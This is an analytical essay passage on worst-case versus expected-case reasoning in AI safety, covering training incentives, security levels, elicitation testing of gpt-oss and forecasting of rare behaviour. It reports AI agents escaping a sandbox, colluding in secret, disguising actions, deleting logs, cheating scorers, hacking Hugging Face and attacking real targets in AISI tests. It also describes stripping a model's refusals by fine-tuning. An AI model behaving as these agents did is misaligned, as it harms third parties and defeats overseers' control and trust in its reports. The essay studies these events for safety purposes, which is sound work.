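Small steps help equally little at either end of the curve, where the situation is nearly hopeless or nearly safe. A large advance helps more when the situation is nearly hopeless, because there is more room for improvement.

A researcher still has to consider how likely each situation is. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and the probability of success is already 99%, and a 10% chance that alignment is hard and the probability of success is 50%. For each small unit of progress, work that helps only if alignment is easy is worth $0.9 \times 0.0099$, or about 0.009, while work that helps only if it is hard is worth $0.1 \times 0.25$, or 0.025. The researcher should therefore concentrate on the hard case, even though the easy case is nine times as likely.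 This holds unless the probability of the hard case is below about 4%.

This is expected-case reasoning, even though it leads the researcher to work on a case they think is unusually bad. But it does not lead them to the worst case. If they thought there was also a 10% chance that alignment was extremely hard, with a 1% probability of success, work on that case would be worth only a twenty-fifth as much as work on the hard one. Someone who thinks failure is more likely than success should work on cases that are better than they expect. Shlegeris finds this point in Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where a security expert thinks a careless project is so unlikely to succeed that small improvements to it are not worth her time.

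The argument depends on the curve having a particular shape, which Shlegeris suggested only as a possibility. It also fails if the researcher's work would not help in the hard case, or if that case is too unlikely.

### Flaws that exist and models that are common

The mistake that Shlegeris had noticed in his own thinking was about how developers train AI systems. They use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on a task. Gradient descent has no intent to cause harm. If some of the models it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are, because a dangerous model can do harm only if training actually produces it. But once a model with harmful goals exists, it may search for a way past its developers' checks, so it matters whether any such way exists.

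Both considerations affect the total risk. Let $f$ be the probability that training produces a model with harmful goals and $g$ the probability that such a model gets past the safeguards:

$$P(\text{harm})=f\times g$$

Suppose the chance $f$ that training produces a dangerous model is 2%, and the safeguards have ten gaps, any of which would let such a model through. If the model is good at finding gaps, the chance $g$ that it gets through is close to 1, so the risk is about 2%. Closing nine gaps leaves the risk at about 2%, because the model will find the tenth. Changing the training so that $f$ falls to 1% halves the risk, even though training could still produce a dangerous model. Developers should therefore use worst-case reasoning to judge the safeguards and expected-case reasoning to judge the training.

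Pope relied on a similar distinction when he criticised Yudkowsky in 2023. He argued that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because gradient descent does not adapt to make the technique fail. He accepted that AI systems face adversaries after release, since some users try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but he argued that the chatbot is not trying to trick itself. He also argued that an AI does not need to be immune to every possible trick. Any person would behave badly under enough pain or exhaustion, and decent people deal with this by avoiding such situations.

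Pope put the probability of doom at around 5%. Someone with that estimate could accept the whole leverage argument, work on unusually bad cases, and still deny that training is adversarial.

Whether a 99% success rate is reassuring depends on how many models people train. If fifty developers each trained a powerful model with a technique that failed independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would be about 39%. If the failures had a common cause, the chance of any failure would be lower, but more models would tend to fail together. A failure rate that is acceptable for one model may therefore be too high for a whole industry, although neither case makes gradient descent an adversary.

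Critics replied that training searches an enormous range of possible programs for one that scores well, and that most of the scoring rules and datasets a developer might choose would lead to a misaligned AI, so developers would need a security mindset to choose the right ones. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often training produces one, and a rule about assuming the worst cannot settle that.

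*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training is adversarial even without an enemy. Developers rely on assumptions about what a system can and cannot learn in training, and they are safe if all of these are true. If one is false, a more capable system is more likely to learn something that depends on the error, so the developers would be better off with a less capable system. The essay calls the situation adversarial for this reason. For example, developers might reward an AI for writing good code and penalise it for security flaws. If they give full marks to a program with a flaw they can't see, they have rewarded the AI for writing hidden flaws.

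A commenter objected that false assumptions can cause disasters in systems that understand nothing, such as nuclear reactors, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. Both points are correct, but the example of the hidden flaw still holds, because it requires only that the system be rewarded for the wrong behaviour. The argument's weakness is that it shows what happens if an assumption is false, but not how likely the assumption is to be false. The essay adds that some of the assumptions are very likely to be false for a superintelligence, such as a system that could develop a prototype of general-purpose nanotechnology within a year. That is another claim about likelihood, and it is less convincing for systems whose work people can still check.

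### Optimisation without malice

Yudkowsky's answer was that optimisation matters more than hostility. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the security expert says that keeping a system out of strange states is much harder when something is selecting for those states than when they arise by accident. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, is a simple example. When a best plan exists, the method can normally find one at a corner of the permitted region, where several limits meet. A plan picked at random would almost never be at a corner, so someone could test a thousand random plans and learn nothing about the one the optimiser picks.

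The biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. In some populations the insects bred less, but in others they took longer to develop or ate more of the eggs and larvae. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* uses the experiment to show that selection can produce an unwelcome result without anything resembling an enemy.

Arbital gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that does whatever will maximise its reward signal. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would train it by controlling the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. The agent would then be doing exactly what its design specifies, so this would not be a malfunction.

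These examples limit Pope's argument. Gradient descent does not favour a model with hidden harmful goals if that model scores no better than a harmless one, so the risk depends on how common such models are. But when a model happens on a cheat that raises its score during training, gradient descent makes it more likely to cheat again. A flaw in the scoring may then matter simply because it exists and the model can find it, much as it would against an attacker.

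### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these took part in the attack.

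Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that the automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all this without improving their scores.

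Hugging Face's investigators came to a different view of the motive. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, they reconstructed about 17,600 actions and believed that the intruder was looking for models, datasets and reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence about motive because they had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. However, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. All the disguised actions they found were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed others.

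Pope's side can point out that nobody has reported evidence that the agents wished to harm OpenAI or Hugging Face. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to this test or a similar one. When agents in the transcripts discussed altering the records of their actions, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not people. A comment on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks and that hiding information helped them do so.

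Training seems to have contributed. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors identified another incentive, which Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports from an article in Fortune. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so one that could not solve its task had nothing to lose by trying to cheat. The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break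 rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

One would expect this if optimisation finds flaws in scoring without any malice. It also supports a remedy Pope favours, which is to stop rewarding AI systems for bad behaviour. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company's plans to make more use of graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. But developers can apply the remedy only to behaviour they notice, and OpenAI found the rise in probing when it reviewed its training records after the attack.

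The agents' lack of malice did little for Hugging Face, which had to deal with hundreds of intruders that searched for weaknesses as hostile hackers would. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not communicate with one another or reach the internet. Once a few agents had found that they could, they told the others, so it made little difference how rarely an agent would have discovered this alone. For the barriers around the test, then, the right assumption was that a capable opponent would find any gap. (How to build such barriers is a matter for the design of guardrails.)

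Knowing the agents' motive would have helped prevent the attack. If the agents had known that the scorer did not check their method, they could have submitted the answers they already had. They would still have cheated, but they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. A developer who assumed only that the agents wanted to do as much damage as possible would not have thought to tell them how the scorer worked, and telling a hostile government the same thing would not have stopped it from attacking.

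The incident is weaker evidence about how often agents behave this way. Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it was outside the scope of their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also describes one agent that called the activity malicious and declined. But the 90% figure is not an estimate for AI agents in general, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test, the test consisted of breaking into software, and many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks and were reading messages from others that had already decided to cheat. *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions the reduced safeguards and possible mistakes in the test environment, but still regards this as a case of a misaligned AI going rogue. That description is reasonable, but misalignment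 in one setting is weak evidence about how often it occurs in others.

Later reports suggest that the attack was not an isolated case. OpenAI at first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it says it now sees the attack as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites* reports that the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that OpenAI agents had collected data from 55 websites and had deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. The firm could not tell whether the agents meant to hide their actions or were working around a test's restrictions.

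On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these cases public. It also describes an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI tightened security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but nobody stopped the training run for another two hours. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

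Even if the figure is right, it is a count, not a rate. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for the July test alone, and nobody outside the company knows how many others it has run or how many had a similar opportunity to misbehave. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, but Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is a personal judgement and that the investigation of the attack did not measure any such rate. An investigation could at least establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR wants investigators to ask this after similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreed scope of the July investigation excluded that question, whether the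 attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

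## Choosing the attacker and measuring what a model could do for them

A planner who assumes a capable opponent still has to decide how capable, because worst-case reasoning without a limit gives no usable design. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would lose 100 units if someone stole its model's weights, and that it can buy one of three grades of protection. Basic protection costs 2 and stops amateurs. Strong protection costs 15 and also stops criminal gangs. Extreme protection costs 60 and also stops foreign intelligence services. The table gives the largest total cost of each option, counting both the protection and any loss from theft.

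| Strongest attacker considered | No protection | Basic | Strong | Extreme | Minimax choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 100 | 2 | 15 | 60 | Basic |
| Criminal gang | 100 | 102 | 15 | 60 | Strong |
| Foreign intelligence service | 100 | 102 | 115 | 60 | Extreme |
| Attacker whom nothing can stop | 100 | 102 | 115 | 160 | No protection |

A planner using minimax buys more protection for the company as they consider stronger attackers, until they consider one whom nothing can stop. In the worst case, the theft then happens whatever the company buys, so the planner buys nothing.

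Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by specifying the attacker in advance. They define a design-basis threat, the strongest attacker a protective system must withstand. For American power reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a well-trained armed group that may have an insider's help, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Its rules do not require operators to defend against attacks by an enemy state. An operator therefore knows what defenses to build, and inspectors can stage mock attacks to check whether the guards could stop such an attacker.

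Once the regulator has set the threat, the engineer's task is a worst-case problem, but choosing the threat involves probabilities and costs. In the example, extreme protection costs 45 units more than strong protection and helps only if a foreign intelligence service attacks. A planner who minimises expected cost would buy it if the probability of such an attack were above 45%. If the theft cost 10,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.45%. Two planners who agree about every attacker's abilities can therefore reasonably choose different design-basis threats if they value the model weights differently.

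### Security levels for model weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues brought this approach to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They sorted attackers into five classes by what RAND calls operational capacity, from lowest to highest: amateurs; professional hackers looking for easy targets; crime syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading states; and those states' top-priority operations. The last two classes may involve the same intelligence service, but they differ in how much effort it devotes to the target.

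Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, describes SL1 as enough against amateur attempts, SL3 as suited to crime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as suited to a company that is a state's priority target. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for each class. A company can use these estimates to see which gaps matter at the level it has chosen.

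Others have since built on the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the top level, which it defines as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach from weights to research ideas, which are harder to protect because someone can pass one on in a short conversation. It lists 44 ways to attack and calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", because the framework describes the protection needed against a given attacker and leaves the choice of attacker to others.

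A single scale also hides differences between attackers of similar strength. An insider with ordinary technical skills may get past a barrier that would stop a group of expert hackers, so a company could meet most of the requirements for a level and still be exposed to one of the attackers that level is meant to cover. A planner needs to know what each attacker starts with, such as inside access, as well as how strong they are.

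The same applies to misuse of a model by its customers. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It said its safeguards must prevent malicious actors from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. To test a requirement like this, engineers also have to specify how skilled the malicious actors are, how long they can keep trying and how many accounts they can open.

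Security levels don't help once a model's weights are public, because the attacker has the weights and the developer can no longer monitor or block anyone. Before release, the developer therefore needs to measure how much harm the chosen attacker could do with the model.

### What a test can establish

Let $E$ be all the methods of elicitation open to the attacker, including prompts, tools and retraining, and let $S(e)$ be how well the model does a harmful task under method $e$. The model's capability for that attacker is the largest value of $S(e)$. Testers have time to try only some of the methods, a set $T$ within $E$, so

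$$\max_{e\in T} S(e)\ \le\ \max_{e\in E} S(e)$$

The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and trying another method can only raise that estimate or leave it unchanged. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for its open-weight models, warns that its cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, since better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

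Testers limit how much computing power an AI agent may use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising this limit changes the agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the whole field appears to progress. An attacker who can use more computing power than the testers allowed may therefore have, in effect, a more capable model.

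The inequality assumes that testers measure $S(e)$ correctly. If a model finds the answers online or exploits a fault in the scoring, its score may overstate its ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Random error can also inflate the estimate, because testers who try many methods and report the best result will tend to pick a lucky one. Correcting a faulty test can lower an estimate, even though stronger elicitation can only raise it.

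Failures are also weaker evidence than successes. One genuine success shows that a model can do a task. If a model fails in all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. After 30 failures the true rate could still be almost 10%, and an attacker with that chance on each attempt would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve.

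### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure the released version's propensity to comply with such requests, which an attacker can change by retraining the model. OpenAI therefore did the retraining itself on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two models.

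The assumed attacker has technical expertise, good tools for training models and the ability to collect specialised data. They can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time, but cannot train a model of this quality from scratch. This upper limit is sensible for a decision about release, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from being given one. The harm that a release adds may therefore be greatest for attackers of intermediate strength.

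OpenAI tested the model in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy for managing severe risks. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful additional help in creating a known biological threat.

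OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing unsafe requests, rewarding it for answers that complied. This cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering the model's scores on general tests. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text.

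The table compares the retrained model with human experts, OpenAI's closed model o3, and three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The comparisons come from the study, and some of the expert baselines come from *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*.

| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
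| Practical biological knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly above all three |
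| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | Not measured | Three points lower | Not compared |

Retraining improved the long answers most. The released model scored zero on them because it refused to reply, while the retrained model scored higher than the experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

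Retraining hardly helped in cybersecurity, where the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training it not to refuse made no difference, and browsing yielded useful information in only 4% of attempts. Most failures had little to do with security. For example, the model misjudged how long commands would take or abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI also tried three other elicitation methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

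OpenAI also ran five longer exercises, in which a model must carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. Every model it tested scored 0% without hints. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports 30 trials per exercise, so a model could still have a success rate of several per cent on any one of them. The scores are better evidence that the models fall far short of a competent professional, whom OpenAI would expect to complete all five.

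A real attacker could keep retrying the capture-the-flag challenges, so OpenAI estimated how many attempts the model would need. It modelled the proportion of challenges solved within $k$ attempts as

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If it is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. From the fitted curve, OpenAI estimated the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. It thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many when searching public code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably would not.

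OpenAI concluded that the retrained model was below "High" in both areas, that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and that it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

### How far the study supports its conclusions

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimates what they could do at worst. It did use prompts designed to get past their refusals, and it tested a commercial research product apparently built on DeepSeek to see how much a browser might help. The uneven comparison makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. A rival that matches the retrained gpt-oss without retraining would probably do at least as well with retraining, so the omission strengthens the case that releasing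 gpt-oss added little risk. But it also means that the study did not measure the worst an attacker could do with the open models already available.

TroubleshootingBench is the exception, because gpt-oss did significantly better on it than rival models even before retraining. Those models might have caught up with retraining, but the study gives no evidence either way.

The comparison with o3 was meant to show that the model was below "High". OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a weaker model should be too. This reasoning is reasonable if the tests cover the abilities that matter and the judgement about o3 was right. But most of the tests replace a dangerous task with a harmless one, such as correcting a routine laboratory procedure. Real-world trials of whether people succeed with a model's help provide a different kind of evidence.

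The assumed attacker was stronger than most real ones in some respects and weaker in others. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could match, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. But the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and the cybersecurity data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The result is the most that one skilled team could achieve in a limited time, so it is still a lower bound on what the model could do for an attacker.

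OpenAI also did not put back the hazardous biological material that it had filtered out of the original training data. It found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model that had seen roughly twice as much biology data, but this is only indirect evidence that restoring the material would bring no quick gain. AISI reported in October 2026 that this kind of filtering was effective in open models of proteins, but that further training might undo its effect. Protein models are very different from chatbots, so the finding is mainly a reason to test what restoring the material would do.

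METR, which reviewed the methods before the release, points out a gap in the threat model. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker might retrain the model heavily for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights. Others could then use the improved model without the skill or money needed to make it. METR says this case was outside the scope of its review. The gap matters because the "High" threshold in biology concerns help for novices, who would be unlikely to retrain the model themselves but could download someone else's version. OpenAI notes in its study that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

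### METR's review and the missing threshold

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, METR and two other reviewers, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11.

The review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated the models' performance, and to run all the models again. OpenAI also added training data closer to that test, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. It rejected a proposal to run every test with a more powerful setup, in which the model makes several attempts and the best is chosen. It had tried this setup on some of the tests and expected little further gain.

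METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A confidentiality agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI said it made such decisions through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

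Whether the models had reached expert level on the multiple-choice test of practical biological knowledge depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time, and no model did better than that. But an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model beat that score.

ProtocolQA had a similarly large influence. METR notes that o3 scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. o3 also scored below the baseline on TroubleshootingBench, which was new. A reviewer suggested leaving ProtocolQA out of the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it detected something the other tests missed. That may well be right, but if one imperfect test does so much to keep a model below the threshold, outsiders need to know the pass mark to judge how close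 the model came.

METR suggests that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least share updated ones with outside reviewers before testing begins. This would stop developers from setting thresholds after seeing the results, though it would not make the tests more accurate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

OpenAI looked for dangerous behaviour by training the model to produce it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests on a small sample of queries to try to predict how bad the worst responses would be in a large deployment. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model may receive billions a day, so rare failures may appear only after release.

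A model's replies vary at random, so the same query may produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability, $p$. Even if every reply in a test was harmless, $p$ was higher for some queries than for others. Their method uses these differences to estimate how much higher the largest $p$ would be in a much larger set of queries.

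It first converts each probability to a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises as $p$ rises. Let $\psi(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi(n)+b$$

Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of $n$. Converting back to probabilities gives

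$$-\log p(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Since $a$ is negative, the right-hand side decreases as $n$ grows, so the probability rises. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the worst has a probability of one in 10,000. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 lowers $-\log_{10} p$ from 6 to 4, which multiplies it by two-thirds. The forecasts in the table apply the same factor to each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

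| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answers if the developer had tried each query once. Yet in a million queries, the worst would work about one time in 15. The total risk is greater still, because many weaker queries also contribute. If query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the earlier formula for at least one failure in repeated attempts becomes

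$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close.

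The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a geometric mean factor of about 3,000 or more. The absolute errors were still small, averaging less than 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

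In most of these experiments, "dangerous" meant that the model produced one particular sentence, because calculating the probability of that sentence takes little computation. A real user would accept any wording that conveyed the same information. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also used the method to forecast whether instructions that assign a model a role, such as medical assistant, would make it choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Those forecasts were accurate too, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and may behave differently when it can act.

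The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. It also needs a sample large enough to show how the extreme scores behave, and because it relies on only ten of those scores, an unusual sample can distort the forecast. Jones and colleagues tested it on at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. The same line could easily be extended to billions of queries, but that forecast would be hard to check.

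A strategic adversary violates the first assumption. The forecast covers people who keep sending the same kinds of queries, and Jones and colleagues say that they studied attackers who do not adapt. Someone who learns from each refusal and changes approach is sampling from a different distribution, where the worst query may be far more effective. The forecast can therefore help estimate what a large number of ordinary users will encounter by chance or through unsophisticated attempts at misuse, but it gives no upper limit for a skilled attacker.

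Deliberate optimisation has the opposite weakness. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find behaviour so rare that no user would ever see it, and can still miss dangerous behaviour if it searches in the wrong place. For an open-weight model, rarity in ordinary use offers little reassurance, because an attacker can retrain the model. For a model available only through a company's website, both measurements are relevant, and a developer relying on only one could miss a serious risk.

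### Tests with the safeguards switched off

AISI has more recently measured what an attacker might get from a model. Its cybersecurity tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert tasks in spring 2026, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. AISI also simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

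Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but two successes show that the model can do it. If its true rate were 20% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Less than a year earlier, all the models in the gpt-oss study had scored zero on its exercises, but those exercises were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

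AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on the longer simulations. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was well below the danger threshold in cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence about the open models an attacker can download now.

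AISI switches off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the most a model can do. In one evaluation in 2026, it disabled the cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking, and gave the agents internet access. Out-Law News reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

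The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised, pointing out that AISI had removed the classifiers and provided an open connection, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI stressed that these versions of the models were not commercially available and that the test did not reflect ordinary use. AISI also said that in future it would not rely on a model to stay within its limits on its own.

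Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, which measures the agents' propensity to attack strangers in an unusual setting. It is not an estimate of how often AI agents do this in general, because it combines models that behaved very differently, on one task that involved hacking, under conditions that few customers would meet. It also does not measure maximum capability, since AISI had asked the agents to solve a challenge, not to attack anyone. The figure is still useful to anyone who plans to run similar agents with similar freedom, and it shows that testers who remove safeguards to measure capability need barriers of their own.

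AISI has since studied the same kind of behaviour in simulations. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the shared components that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations do not show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

The capability scores are easier to use, as long as the attacker is specified. Someone who has stolen the weights can remove the safeguards, so a test without safeguards approximates that attacker's situation, although they may find better elicitation methods than AISI did. A customer has to get past the safeguards first. If the chance of doing so is $b$ and the chance of then completing the attack is $s$, the customer's overall chance is $b \times s$. Tests with the safeguards off help estimate $s$ but not $b$.

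Even $s$ applies only to the simulated target. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), an article by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. A real network may be better or worse defended than the simulation, so $s$ could be too high or too low for any particular victim.

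## How policy and forecasting estimate expected harm

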